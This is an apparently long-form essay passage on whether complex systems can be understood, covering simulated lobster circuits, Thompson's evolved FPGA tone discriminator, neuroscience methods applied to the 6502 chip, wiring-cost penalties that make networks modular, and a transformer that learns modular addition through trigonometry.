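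When Eldar and colleagues filtered their models of the fruit fly embryo, the few that remained shared a feature that pointed to the mechanism. Filtering the lobster model produced only one firm limit, and the other results were tendencies. The pacemaker acts on each of the other cells through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the circuits that passed, for example, the fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. A slow synapse takes longer to release its target, so PY rebounds after LP. Experiments on real animals had suggested the same arrangement.

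These circuits can be described as having one mechanism or many, depending on the level of detail. They have the same three cells and broadly the same pattern of inhibition and rebound, though a synapse that some use has zero strength in others. A biologist who knows this pattern can explain the order of the bursts, but may need measurements from a particular lobster to predict what happens when a drug weakens one of its synapses.

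Prinz and colleagues simulated only three cells and had written every equation in the simulation, but even complete knowledge of a circuit did not always lead to an explanation. Some failures were easy to understand, such as circuits in which PY fired before LP because LP had the strong slow synapse. For many others, they found no immediately obvious explanation of the circuit's behaviour. Five circuits with identical synapses produced five very different patterns because their cells differed.

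The 2.2% figure depends on which synaptic strengths went into the grid, and Prinz and colleagues had selected the cells from a library of almost 1.7 million models because they already behaved like their biological counterparts. The figure is therefore not the probability that a random circuit will work. The model also can't show that animals use very different settings, only that they could get by with them. Experimenters had already measured severalfold differences between animals in the membrane currents of the same identified neuron. This supports the idea for cells, but the model allowed a much wider range for synapses. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and simulations to dispute the inference from model to animal.

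Later work has found regularities that hold across the different circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 generated circuits with different settings and similar outputs, all with an added current that responds to chemical signals. When researchers changed each circuit's settings, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. So a biologist who doesn't know a particular circuit's settings can still predict something about which interventions are likely to disrupt it.

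### A circuit that evolved without design rules

Biologists can recognise the parts of the lobster's circuit and draw its wiring diagram. But *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit whose complete wiring diagram leaves out some of the parts that matter.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. The experiment used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, with 1,800 bits specifying what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. This is easy with a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought it couldn't be done. Each cell responds in less than five billionths of a second,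 whereas the waves repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the result with a formula that amounts to

score ∝ |k₁S₁ − k₁₀S₁₀|

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the total output for the two tones. The constants k₁ and k₁₀ ensured that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores, with an average of 2.7 mutations in each.

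At first, no circuit showed any ability to do the task. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,550 its output formed waves that would look absurd to a digital designer. Around generation 4,100 the last visible errors disappeared. The run lasted 5,000 generations, or about a quarter of a million tests, and took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tested which cells the final circuit needed. A program held the output of one randomly chosen cell after another constant, and undid the change whenever performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Several of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. In one case performance collapsed even though the cell's own output was not connected to anything, but two working connections did pass through that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells might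 affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit's performance also depended on temperature and on the particular piece of silicon it ran on. It worked across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but heating the chip with a light bulb or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C the output was no longer perfectly steady. When Thompson loaded the same design into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

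Ordinary chips avoid these problems because engineers follow rules that physics doesn't impose. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that can produce any voltage within its range, but it quickly settles near the top or bottom of that range when its inputs stay constant. Engineers treat the two extremes as 1 and 0, and let signals feed back only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle. According to Thompson, human designers have to divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. The evolved circuit followed none of these rules. Nothing in the encoding or the score favoured modules, and the score didn't penalise wiring. Other researchers have since tried such a penalty.

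Thompson and a colleague later worked out much of how the circuit operates. They began by treating it as ordinary logic, although it broke the rules for logic circuits. They found that whenever the input goes high, all the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three sections stop within about 20 billionths of a second. The third section, a loop that holds the output, is also still. The input stays high for half a millisecond at 1 kHz and a twentieth of a millisecond at 10 kHz. Nothing in the circuit appears to change during that time, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high.

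They looked for hidden activity in the chip, but its power consumption fell to its resting level, internal signals stayed constant, and a detector they built for very short pulses found none. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips could do the task. They also traced the circuit's evolution back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its logic diagram was identical to its parent's, even though the parent couldn't tell the tones apart.

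From this they reconstructed most of the mechanism. When the input drops, the first section starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse. The other two sections convert this difference into a steady output, and a simulation of this stage worked. Most of the unconnected cells lie beside the wires that carry these signals, where they probably alter small delays that the circuit relies on. But Thompson and his colleague never worked out how the first section retains the pulse's length while the circuit is still. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

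This partial explanation still let them predict an important aspect of the circuit's behaviour without knowing how it measures time. Because every high input resets the whole circuit, it is very unlikely to drift into some strange state after months of normal operation, a failure that no brief test could have ruled out.

The evolved circuit is harder to read than a conventional one because evolution could exploit any physical effect that raised the score. Gradient descent can similarly keep whatever reduces the loss. Training may produce a tangled network, but it cannot produce the equivalent of the unconnected cells, because every influence of one unit on another passes through an operation that researchers can list.

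### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

A conventional chip allows the opposite test, because engineers already know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated one as if it were an organism and applied popular neuroscience methods to it. This let them see whether the methods would recover what engineers know, a check nobody can make for a brain.

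The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and game consoles. Others had already photographed it and traced its wiring, which gave Jonas and Kording a complete map of its 3,510 transistors. They simulated the chip as it ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. They could record every transistor without noise and repeat any experiment exactly.

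They first analysed the wiring, as neuroscientists do when they sort brain cells into types. An algorithm grouped transistors with similar connections and found some real regularities. But the transistors in different groups were physically alike, and the groups did not show what any transistor computed.

Next, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were necessary for one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but not for the other two. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which add binary digits and pass on a carry. If only one game needs a carry at a particular digit while it starts, disabling a transistor that produces that carry will stop only that game. A neuroscientist who found a brain region with similar effects might wrongly conclude that it was specialised for one behaviour.

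Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, the tendency of a cell to respond most to a certain kind of stimulus. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of brightness in the most recent pixel on the screen. The correlation was real but did not reveal the transistors' function, because the path from them to the screen is long and indirect. Most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated with each other, as pairs of neurons often are.

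Other methods summarised the activity of larger areas. Averaging activity over a region of the chip, much as an electrode in the brain picks up the combined signal of many cells, produced rhythms that resembled brain recordings but didn't identify any computation. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, found influences between regions, such as from the part that decodes instructions to the registers that hold numbers. It couldn't show what passed between them. The last method compressed the activity of all the transistors into a few shared patterns. Some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real features of the chip but explain little about how it runs a game.

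Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the data but missed the hierarchy in how the processor handles information, and that collecting more data would not fix this. Engineers describe the chip as transistors that form logic gates, gates that form adders and registers, and larger units that carry out instructions. At each level they can ignore most of the detail below. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an investigator could test each module, describe its function, and use the wiring diagram to assemble the whole. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of this kind.

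Engineers can understand the 6502 because they know its conventions as well as its physics. They know which voltages count as 1 and 0, when to read them, and what each instruction means. For example, the instruction numbered 169 makes this processor load the next number in memory into a register called the accumulator. Nothing about silicon requires 169 to have that meaning, so an investigator without the table of instructions would have to discover the instructions' meanings by giving the chip chosen inputs and watching what it did, as with the genetic code.

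But a microprocessor may be an unfairly difficult stand-in for a brain or a neural network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that engineers deliberately isolate the levels of a computer from one another. The people who designed the transistors knew nothing about the games, and a game can run on different hardware, so there is little reason for any transistor to track what happens on the screen. In a brain, development and learning gradually adjust the cells in response to how the whole system performs, and training does something similar to a network. This should create closer links between individual parts and the outside world, and researchers have found brain cells that respond to a particular person and network features that steer behaviour in predictable ways.

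The objection is a plausible explanation of why the same methods have done better on brains and networks than on the chip, but it doesn't make them reliable. Disabling transistors gave a clear, repeatable and wrong answer about function, and a researcher who disables part of a network can make the same mistake. The neuroscientist also accepts that finding such links is far from fully explaining how either system produces its behaviour.

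### What complete access can and cannot do

Network researchers can observe and change anything in a network, much as Jonas and Kording could with the chip, while neuroscientists are still struggling even to map which brain cells connect. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies how networks work internally, listed the advantages this access gives network researchers in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

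Neural networks also have some advantages for researchers that the chip lacked. Image networks often reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, which greatly reduces the number of different neurons to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of an image classifier called InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct ones, so people can examine them all. Researchers can also start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates a neuron, which helps them tell whether the neuron detects a whole dog's head or only an ear. And because everyone can study an identical copy of the network, research groups can build on each other's findings.

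Olah recommended exploiting these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of a neuroscience conference that year, Olah later told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who can't work out the models probably won't work out the brain either.

Most of these advantages help researchers test hypotheses rather than think of them, and Olah acknowledges that researchers don't know the range of functions a neuron might perform. Jonas and Kording's results show how much this matters, since perfect recordings and wiring data did not lead to the idea of an adder. But they tested methods from neuroscience, and network researchers can also try to read an algorithm directly from the weights.

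Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, examined the more basic task of finding the relevant part of a network. They considered simple layered networks that give a yes-or-no output. A set of neurons, with the connections among them, counts as a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network, either for one chosen input or for every possible input. The task is to decide whether a network contains a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons.

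With complete access, anyone can test a candidate on one input by running it, but there can be too many candidates to test them all. A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions of the problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can always solve them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

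One of their proofs uses a well-known puzzle. Given some points, with lines joining certain pairs, are there k points that are all joined to one another? Such a group is called a clique, and it contains k(k − 1)/2 lines. Computer scientists already knew that finding cliques is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to convert any such drawing into a network of four layers, with as many neurons as the drawing has points and lines, plus two. They chose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of

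k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the drawing has a clique of k points. For a clique of three, that is a circuit of eight neurons. Anyone with a fast method for finding the smallest circuit could therefore use it to find cliques quickly.

Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. The problem stays hard even if the network has few inputs and outputs or small weights, or if the circuit itself is small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that limits on networks might play the role that physical limits play in biology. Small weights do limit what a network can compute, but by themselves they don't make its circuits easy to find.

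These results concern the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues constructed the network in the proof to encode a puzzle, and trained networks may be much easier to analyse. Researchers may also be satisfied with a circuit that is somewhat larger than necessary, or that reproduces the network's behaviour only most of the time. However, finding a circuit is only the start of an explanation. The search for Thompson's 32 working cells succeeded, but it was difficult to find out what they did.

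Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that use extra knowledge about a network's structure or that apply only to more restricted architectures. Systems biologists already rely on such a restriction. They explain how genes regulate one another by looking for small, recurring wiring patterns, and Olah notes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) that many of their methods assume a sparse graph, in which each element connects to only a few others. Neural networks are not sparse by default, so researchers cannot apply these methods to them directly.

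## Networks evolved or trained with a cost on wiring

Thompson's circuit could include any connection that raised its score, with no penalty for extra connections. In a nervous system, connections take up space and use energy. If these limits help make living things understandable, an artificial network should become easier to understand when its wiring is penalized in a similar way. Researchers have tested this by evolving or training networks on the same task with and without a wiring penalty.

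### Wiring economy

Nerve cells send signals along fibres called axons. An animal has to grow and maintain every axon and supply the energy for its signals, which take longer to arrive when the axon is longer. Studies of several nervous systems suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring close to the minimum, either by making long connections rare or by placing cells near the ones they connect to. Neuroscientists call this wiring economy.

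Brains still contain some long connections, which let distant regions communicate quickly. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (Kim, Larsen and Parkes, 2023) describes the brain as economising on space, material and time. A long axon uses more space and material to save time.

As early as 1899, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that pressure to save wiring might also make nervous systems modular. A modular network splits into densely connected groups with few links between them. The usual measure of this is a score called Q, which compares the share of links that fall inside the groups with the share that would fall there by chance:

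Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to that group's members. Suppose six points form two triangles, with one extra link joining the triangles. The network has seven links, and each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. If all six points were linked to one another, the same division would give a Q of −0.1.

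A program tries many divisions and reports the highest Q it finds. Researchers adjust the formula slightly for networks whose links have a direction. In either version, Q depends only on where the links are, so a high score does not show what any group does.

### A retina with eight pixels

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested Ramón y Cajal's idea with simulated evolution. The networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to detect whether both sides contained an object. A person would probably check each side separately and then combine the answers.

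Each network had up to 14 neurons in three layers between the inputs and a single output. Every connection was either absent or had a strength of −2, −1, 1 or 2. The program tested a population of 1,000 networks on all 256 possible patterns, copied the better networks more often, and mutated the copies by adding, removing or changing connections. It repeated this for 25,000 generations.

Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials of each of two conditions. In one, the program selected networks only for correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The program placed the neurons where they would make this sum smallest before measuring the lengths. It applied the connection cost only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more.

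The median Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. Clune and colleagues then divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different groups. They did in 56% of the trials with the cost and in none of the trials without it. In 39% of the trials with the cost, the network contained one neuron whose output perfectly indicated whether there was an object on the left and another that did the same for the right. No network evolved without the cost had such a pair. So in at least 17% of the trials with the cost, the wiring separated the two sides but the network had no such pair of neurons.

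Penalizing connections did not hurt performance. The median network evolved with the penalty answered every pattern correctly, while the median network evolved without it got 98% right. Clune and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer connections has fewer numbers to adjust, and that a mutation in a modular network does less damage elsewhere. They claim only that evolution may reach a good modular network more easily, not that the best modular network is better than the best non-modular one.

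Modular networks also adapted faster. Clune and colleagues took networks with perfect scores and changed the question from whether there were objects on both sides to whether there was an object on either side. The networks evolved with a cost on wiring needed a median of 3 generations to reach a perfect score again, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

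Several controls suggest that the cost itself caused these differences. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, had a similar effect. Neither replacing the cost with a random number nor making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them had this effect. Clune and colleagues also scrambled the positions of the inputs, because the left–right split could have arisen just from the left inputs being next to one another. The cost still raised Q, to 0.35.

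### Perfect scores without modules

If only modular networks could have solved the problem, selection for performance alone would have produced them, so Clune and colleagues looked for good solutions of every kind. There were about 10⁹⁰ possible networks, too many to test, and a random sample of more than two billion contained none that performed well. The team therefore wrote a search program that favoured both high scores and networks whose wiring cost and modularity differed from those it had already found.

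The program found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range from highly modular to non-modular, so selection for performance alone did not favor the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were modular, so selecting for less wiring as well moved the population toward them.

This is direct evidence for one step of the argument from physical constraints, that demanding good performance does not by itself favour networks whose parts people can recognise. Adding a cost that resembles a physical one did favour them. But the map of solutions only shows which networks exist. Gradient descent may reach some perfect solutions much more often than others, even when they have the same loss, so it won't necessarily produce a tangled network whenever one is possible.

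### Goals that change

Modules can also evolve when the goal keeps changing. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits toward a fixed goal, and the circuits came out tangled. They then switched every 20 generations between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways, as "both sides" and "either side" do in the retina task. They called such goals modularly varying. The switching produced modular circuits whose parts matched the subproblems. After a switch, a circuit with a separate part for each subproblem only has to change how it combines the answers.

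Their circuits also contained network motifs, small wiring patterns that occur much more often than they would in a comparable random network. A common motif in living cells is the feed-forward loop, in which gene A switches on gene B, and both act on gene C. If C needs A and B together, a brief burst of A doesn't switch it on, because A is gone before enough B has built up. A good first guess about this loop is therefore that it filters out brief bursts. But if either A or B is enough to switch on C, the loop responds to the burst at once and delays switching C off. So a motif gives biologists a short list of possible functions, but they need to know how the parts combine their inputs to choose among them.

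Clune and colleagues compared a connection cost with varying goals on the retina task. With a fixed goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and more than they did when the goals changed too slowly. Combining the two produced the most modularity. The varying-goals theory requires an environment that changes in the right way and at the right speed, whereas a connection cost can exist in any environment.

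Whether wiring costs explain modularity throughout biology is less clear. They make sense for axons, but signalling molecules inside a bacterium diffuse without wires. Clune and colleagues suggest that such systems have other costs, since a protein has limited surface for others to bind to and a gene has limited room nearby for the molecules that regulate it. They did not test this. The evidence that varying goals produce modularity is also unsettled. Clune and colleagues obtained the effect in their simulations, but another team tentatively reported that it could not replicate the 2005 experiment.

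The way mutations change interactions may also matter. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that mutations which add a random number to the strength of an interaction rarely lead to modules. Mutations that multiply the strength by a random number are more likely to, because they tend to keep weak interactions weak. They can produce modules when the task itself has separate parts, even without a penalty on connections or a changing goal.

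Changing goals and mutation rules are more like training constraints than physical ones. If they are enough to produce modules, an artificial network might develop modules without a wiring penalty modeled on axons. A language model's training text contains a huge range of tasks with shared subproblems, although the tasks are mixed together rather than presented one after another.

### Charging for distance during training

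Training by gradient descent can also include a wiring cost, as an extra term in the loss. A common version, L1 regularisation, adds up the absolute values of all the weights. This term drives many weights toward zero, but it does not depend on where the neurons are. Position has no meaning in an ordinary layer, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections does not change what the network computes.

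Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position and charged more for longer connections:

L = L_task + λ Σ d|w|

Here d is the length of a connection, w is its weight, and λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. They added a smaller penalty for biases. Gradient descent could get stuck with some long connections, so their program occasionally swapped two neurons if this shortened the wiring. They called the method brain-inspired modular training.

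The researchers trained one network to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, two formulas with no inputs in common. The network split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. They trained another network to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one of its layers, only one neuron remained active, and its activity closely followed the quantity under the square root. The network had few enough connections left that the researchers could write short formulas for what those connections did.

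The penalty on wiring had little effect on classification accuracy, which fell from 98.5% to 98.0% for handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other tasks. When the networks computed formulas, the error rose by between about a quarter and about elevenfold, but remained small. All the networks were tiny, and each experiment took at most two hours on a laptop processor. Liu, Gan and Tegmark said it was unclear whether the method would work on larger problems.

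Some of the gain in readability comes from how the network is drawn. Swapping neurons puts related ones side by side, which makes their grouping visible without changing the computation. The penalty on the weights changes the computation by removing connections that the network would otherwise use.

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each step and so can remember earlier inputs. The network had 400 neurons on a square grid and learned 20 simple tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. About 100 neurons ended up doing nearly all the computation. The researchers grouped these neurons by which tasks affected their activity, and found that neurons in the same group were neighbours far more often than in 10,000 random rearrangements. In networks trained with ordinary L1 regularisation,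 or with no penalty at all, the groups were scattered as if at random.

Recurrent networks can develop such groups without a penalty on distance. The penalty placed each group in one area and strengthened the connections within it, so a researcher could see the groups on a map. For a given number of active neurons or wiring length, the network's error was lower than with L1 regularisation in the main experiment and about the same in variations on it.

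### Fewer ways to be modular

Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced a related design in 2023, the spatially embedded recurrent network. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, studied how its cost limits the solutions that training finds. They arranged 100 neurons in a three-dimensional box and used the loss

L = L_task + γ Σ |w · d · c|

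The new quantity, c, is the communicability of two neurons, which measures how easily a signal can spread from one to the other by any route, with long routes counting for less. The penalty is therefore largest for strong, long connections between neurons that can already communicate well. Its overall strength is set by γ, as it was by λ before.

In the main task, the network was shown a goal in one corner of a small grid and, after the goal disappeared, had to choose from memory whichever of two options was closer to it. A separate set of networks, whose neurons communicated in brief pulses like real nerve cells, learned to recognise spoken digits. On both tasks, networks trained with the new wiring penalty became more modular than those trained with L1 regularisation.

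Sheeran and colleagues also measured the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total strength. Among the spatially embedded networks, the more modular ones had lower entropy. Networks trained with L1 regularisation could be modular and still have high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues concluded that a network can be modular in many ways, but that the spatial constraint allows only a small range of them. Physical constraints in biology similarly limit what can exist.

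They describe the resulting connections as "readily interpretable", but in a narrow sense. Longer connections tended to be weaker, so knowing the distance between two neurons helps explain the strength of the link between them. The correlation was only −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so distance leaves most of the variation unexplained. Knowing the distance also does little to explain what the neurons compute. Earlier work on these networks found mixed selectivity, in which a neuron responds to a combination of variables. Such a neuron is hard to describe with a single concept, even if its wiring is orderly.

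These results can't show how much the wiring penalty reduces performance, because Sheeran and colleagues analysed only networks that reached a minimum accuracy, which was 90% on the memory task and 45% on the spoken digits.

Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, measured how such constraints affect accuracy. They trained networks of 100 units, each representing a region in the left half of the human brain, on a difficult memory task. Unconstrained networks reached 92% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74% in networks that could receive input only through units in the visual area and give output only through units in areas for higher-level thought. Networks with these restrictions and a wiring penalty based on the real distances between brain regions reached 76%. Nearly all the loss therefore came from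 restricting where information enters and leaves. Adding the penalty also cut the restricted networks' training time to little more than half.

Only the networks with the distance penalty predicted brain scans of people doing a different memory task better than random patterns did. Networks with a scrambled version of the brain's geometry also outperformed random patterns, but by less. So the brain's layout helps determine its large-scale patterns of activity. This makes the network's activity easier to relate to a map of the brain, but researchers still have to find out how the network remembers.

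### Does fixed wiring make the brain readable?

Some people think fixed wiring does more to make networks understandable than a penalty on wiring does. In an online discussion of whether large networks are bound to be inscrutable, Nathan Helm-Burger, who had spent years studying the brain, agreed that individual nerve cells are harder to interpret than artificial neurons. But he thought the brain as a whole was easier to understand, because genes lay down its long-range wiring before birth and a neuron can shift its connections only a little afterwards. He compared such a connection to a cable from a house in San Diego to one neighbourhood of Manhattan, whose far end can move a few buildings along but not to Washington. The fixed long-range wiring is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. Helm-Burger wanted engineers to build AI systems from separate networks, joined in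 fixed ways through narrow channels.

Another commenter replied that artificial networks also have completely fixed wiring. Training changes only the connection strengths, which is enough to produce an enormous variety of functions. Helm-Burger said he was preparing a longer answer.

The reply is correct about fixed wiring in general. But in a typical layer of an artificial network, every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring barely restricts where a function ends up, and retraining the network from a different starting point may move it. The brain's long-range wiring is fixed, selective and much the same in everyone, so an anatomist who finds the visual area in one person knows where to look in the next. Helm-Burger's argument is therefore stronger if it rests on which connections are missing rather than on the wiring being fixed.

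In an experiment by Beyh and colleagues, fixing where signals entered and left the network, without penalising the connections in between, produced no spatial organisation in its activity. Helm-Burger's proposal would also restrict the internal connections, and language models trained to have few connections now provide a test of one form of that idea.

### Limits on activity

Brains also have to reduce the energy they use for signalling. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few simple limits explain why single nerve cells so often have jobs that people can name. For example, a cell can't fire a negative number of times per second, and firing takes energy.

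A small calculation shows how the two limits work together. Suppose two neurons must carry two independent quantities, x and y, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. They could carry one quantity each, or the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The next layer can recover x and y equally well from either code. If activity could be negative, the two codes would also use the same energy, measured as the average squared activity.

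Each neuron must add a constant to keep its activity from falling below zero. A neuron that carries only x needs a constant of 1, but one that carries a mixture needs √2, because the mixture can fall as low as −√2. The total energy is then 8/3 for the separate code and 14/3 for the mixed one. A network that saves energy will therefore give each neuron one quantity.

The outcome depends on the data as well as the limits. If x and y are never extreme at the same time, so that |x| + |y| never exceeds 1, the mixtures need a constant of only 1/√2 and become the more efficient code. Someone looking for neurons that represent x or y alone would then find only neurons that respond to both. Whittington and Dorrell use this dependence to explain why grid cells, brain cells that map an animal's surroundings, sometimes distort their maps near a reward.

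Energy can also influence which algorithm a network learns. For example, suppose four points sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, and a third coordinate separates the two classes by a gap. If the gap is large, a network uses two neurons to classify the points by that coordinate. If the gap is small, it uses four neurons, one for each point. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy needed for each solution can account for the switch. Both solutions classify the points correctly, and inspecting the individual neurons is enough to tell which one the network uses.

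Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ali and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to save energy. The network received sequences of handwritten digits, and training reduced the total input to its neurons without scoring its predictions. The network performed well on the task, and its neurons acquired recognisable roles. Some came to predict the next input, while those that received the images learned to inhibit themselves.

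Many artificial networks already have similar limits, because their neurons' activations can't fall below zero and their training penalises large weights. This supports Gurnee and colleagues' view of training constraints, but not for every part of a network. A transformer's residual stream, for example, can hold negative values. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where researchers often can't say what the task is.

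### What the modules do

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew a sensible way to divide the task. The retina problem has left and right halves, and the formulas have visible parts. People can easily read a network's modules when the modules match a division they already have in mind. It is harder to say whether people could read the modules when no such division exists.

Clune and colleagues tried one task of this sort, in which a network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The answer depends on all the inputs, so checking the left and right sides separately isn't enough. The wiring cost still made the networks more modular than selection for performance alone, though less modular than on the original task. The modularity score Q would be the same whether one of these modules counted the lit pixels among its inputs or computed something that has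 no short description.

A sparse network can also spread one concept over several neurons. Liu, Gan and Tegmark trained a small transformer with their distance penalty to infer a multiplier from one example and apply it to a new number. Very few neurons stayed active, and the important ones were easy to identify. But the multiplier was encoded jointly by pairs of neurons, not by any single neuron, and a simple weighted sum could not recover it.

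In another of their experiments, a network learned modular addition on a clock face of 59 numbers. It formed three parallel modules, which the researchers compared to voters whose majority decides the answer. The comparison is easy to grasp but does not predict the effect of disabling a module very well. If each of three voters is usually right, the other two should usually agree after one is removed. When the researchers disabled one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The modules evidently relied on one another more than independent voters would.

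The arrangement of the network also depended on its starting weights. When Liu, Gan and Tegmark added noise of about one part in a million to these weights, the modules stayed in mostly the same places, but the wiring between the second layer and the output was quite different. With other random starting weights, the number of modules changed too, although it was usually an odd number. A researcher who has worked out what each module does in one of these networks may therefore have to start again with the next.

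## Small networks that learn modular addition

Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave one of their networks the task of modular addition, in which the count starts again once it passes a fixed number, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, or 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), but the modulus can be any whole number. A person would add the numbers and subtract the modulus if the total was too large. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on the task and found that it used trigonometry, which nobody had built into it.

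Their modulus was 113. The network had one attention layer and 512 neurons. It received two numbers, a and b, scored each of the 113 possible answers, and chose the one with the highest score. Each number was given to the network as a separate symbol, so it had to learn even the order of the numbers from examples. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

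The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on questions it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### Adding by turning

The network turns each number a into an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which amounts to placing the numbers around a circle. It then adds the two angles with identities found in school textbooks:

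cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nothing has to be subtracted when the total passes 113, because a full turn ends where it began. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for any other.

For example, an ordinary clock with k = 1 can be used to add 8 and 6. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 becomes 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock.

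The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours on the clock, which score 0.87. A second frequency, k = 5, places the numbers around the circle in a different order, and adding the two scores widens the gap.

| Candidate answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
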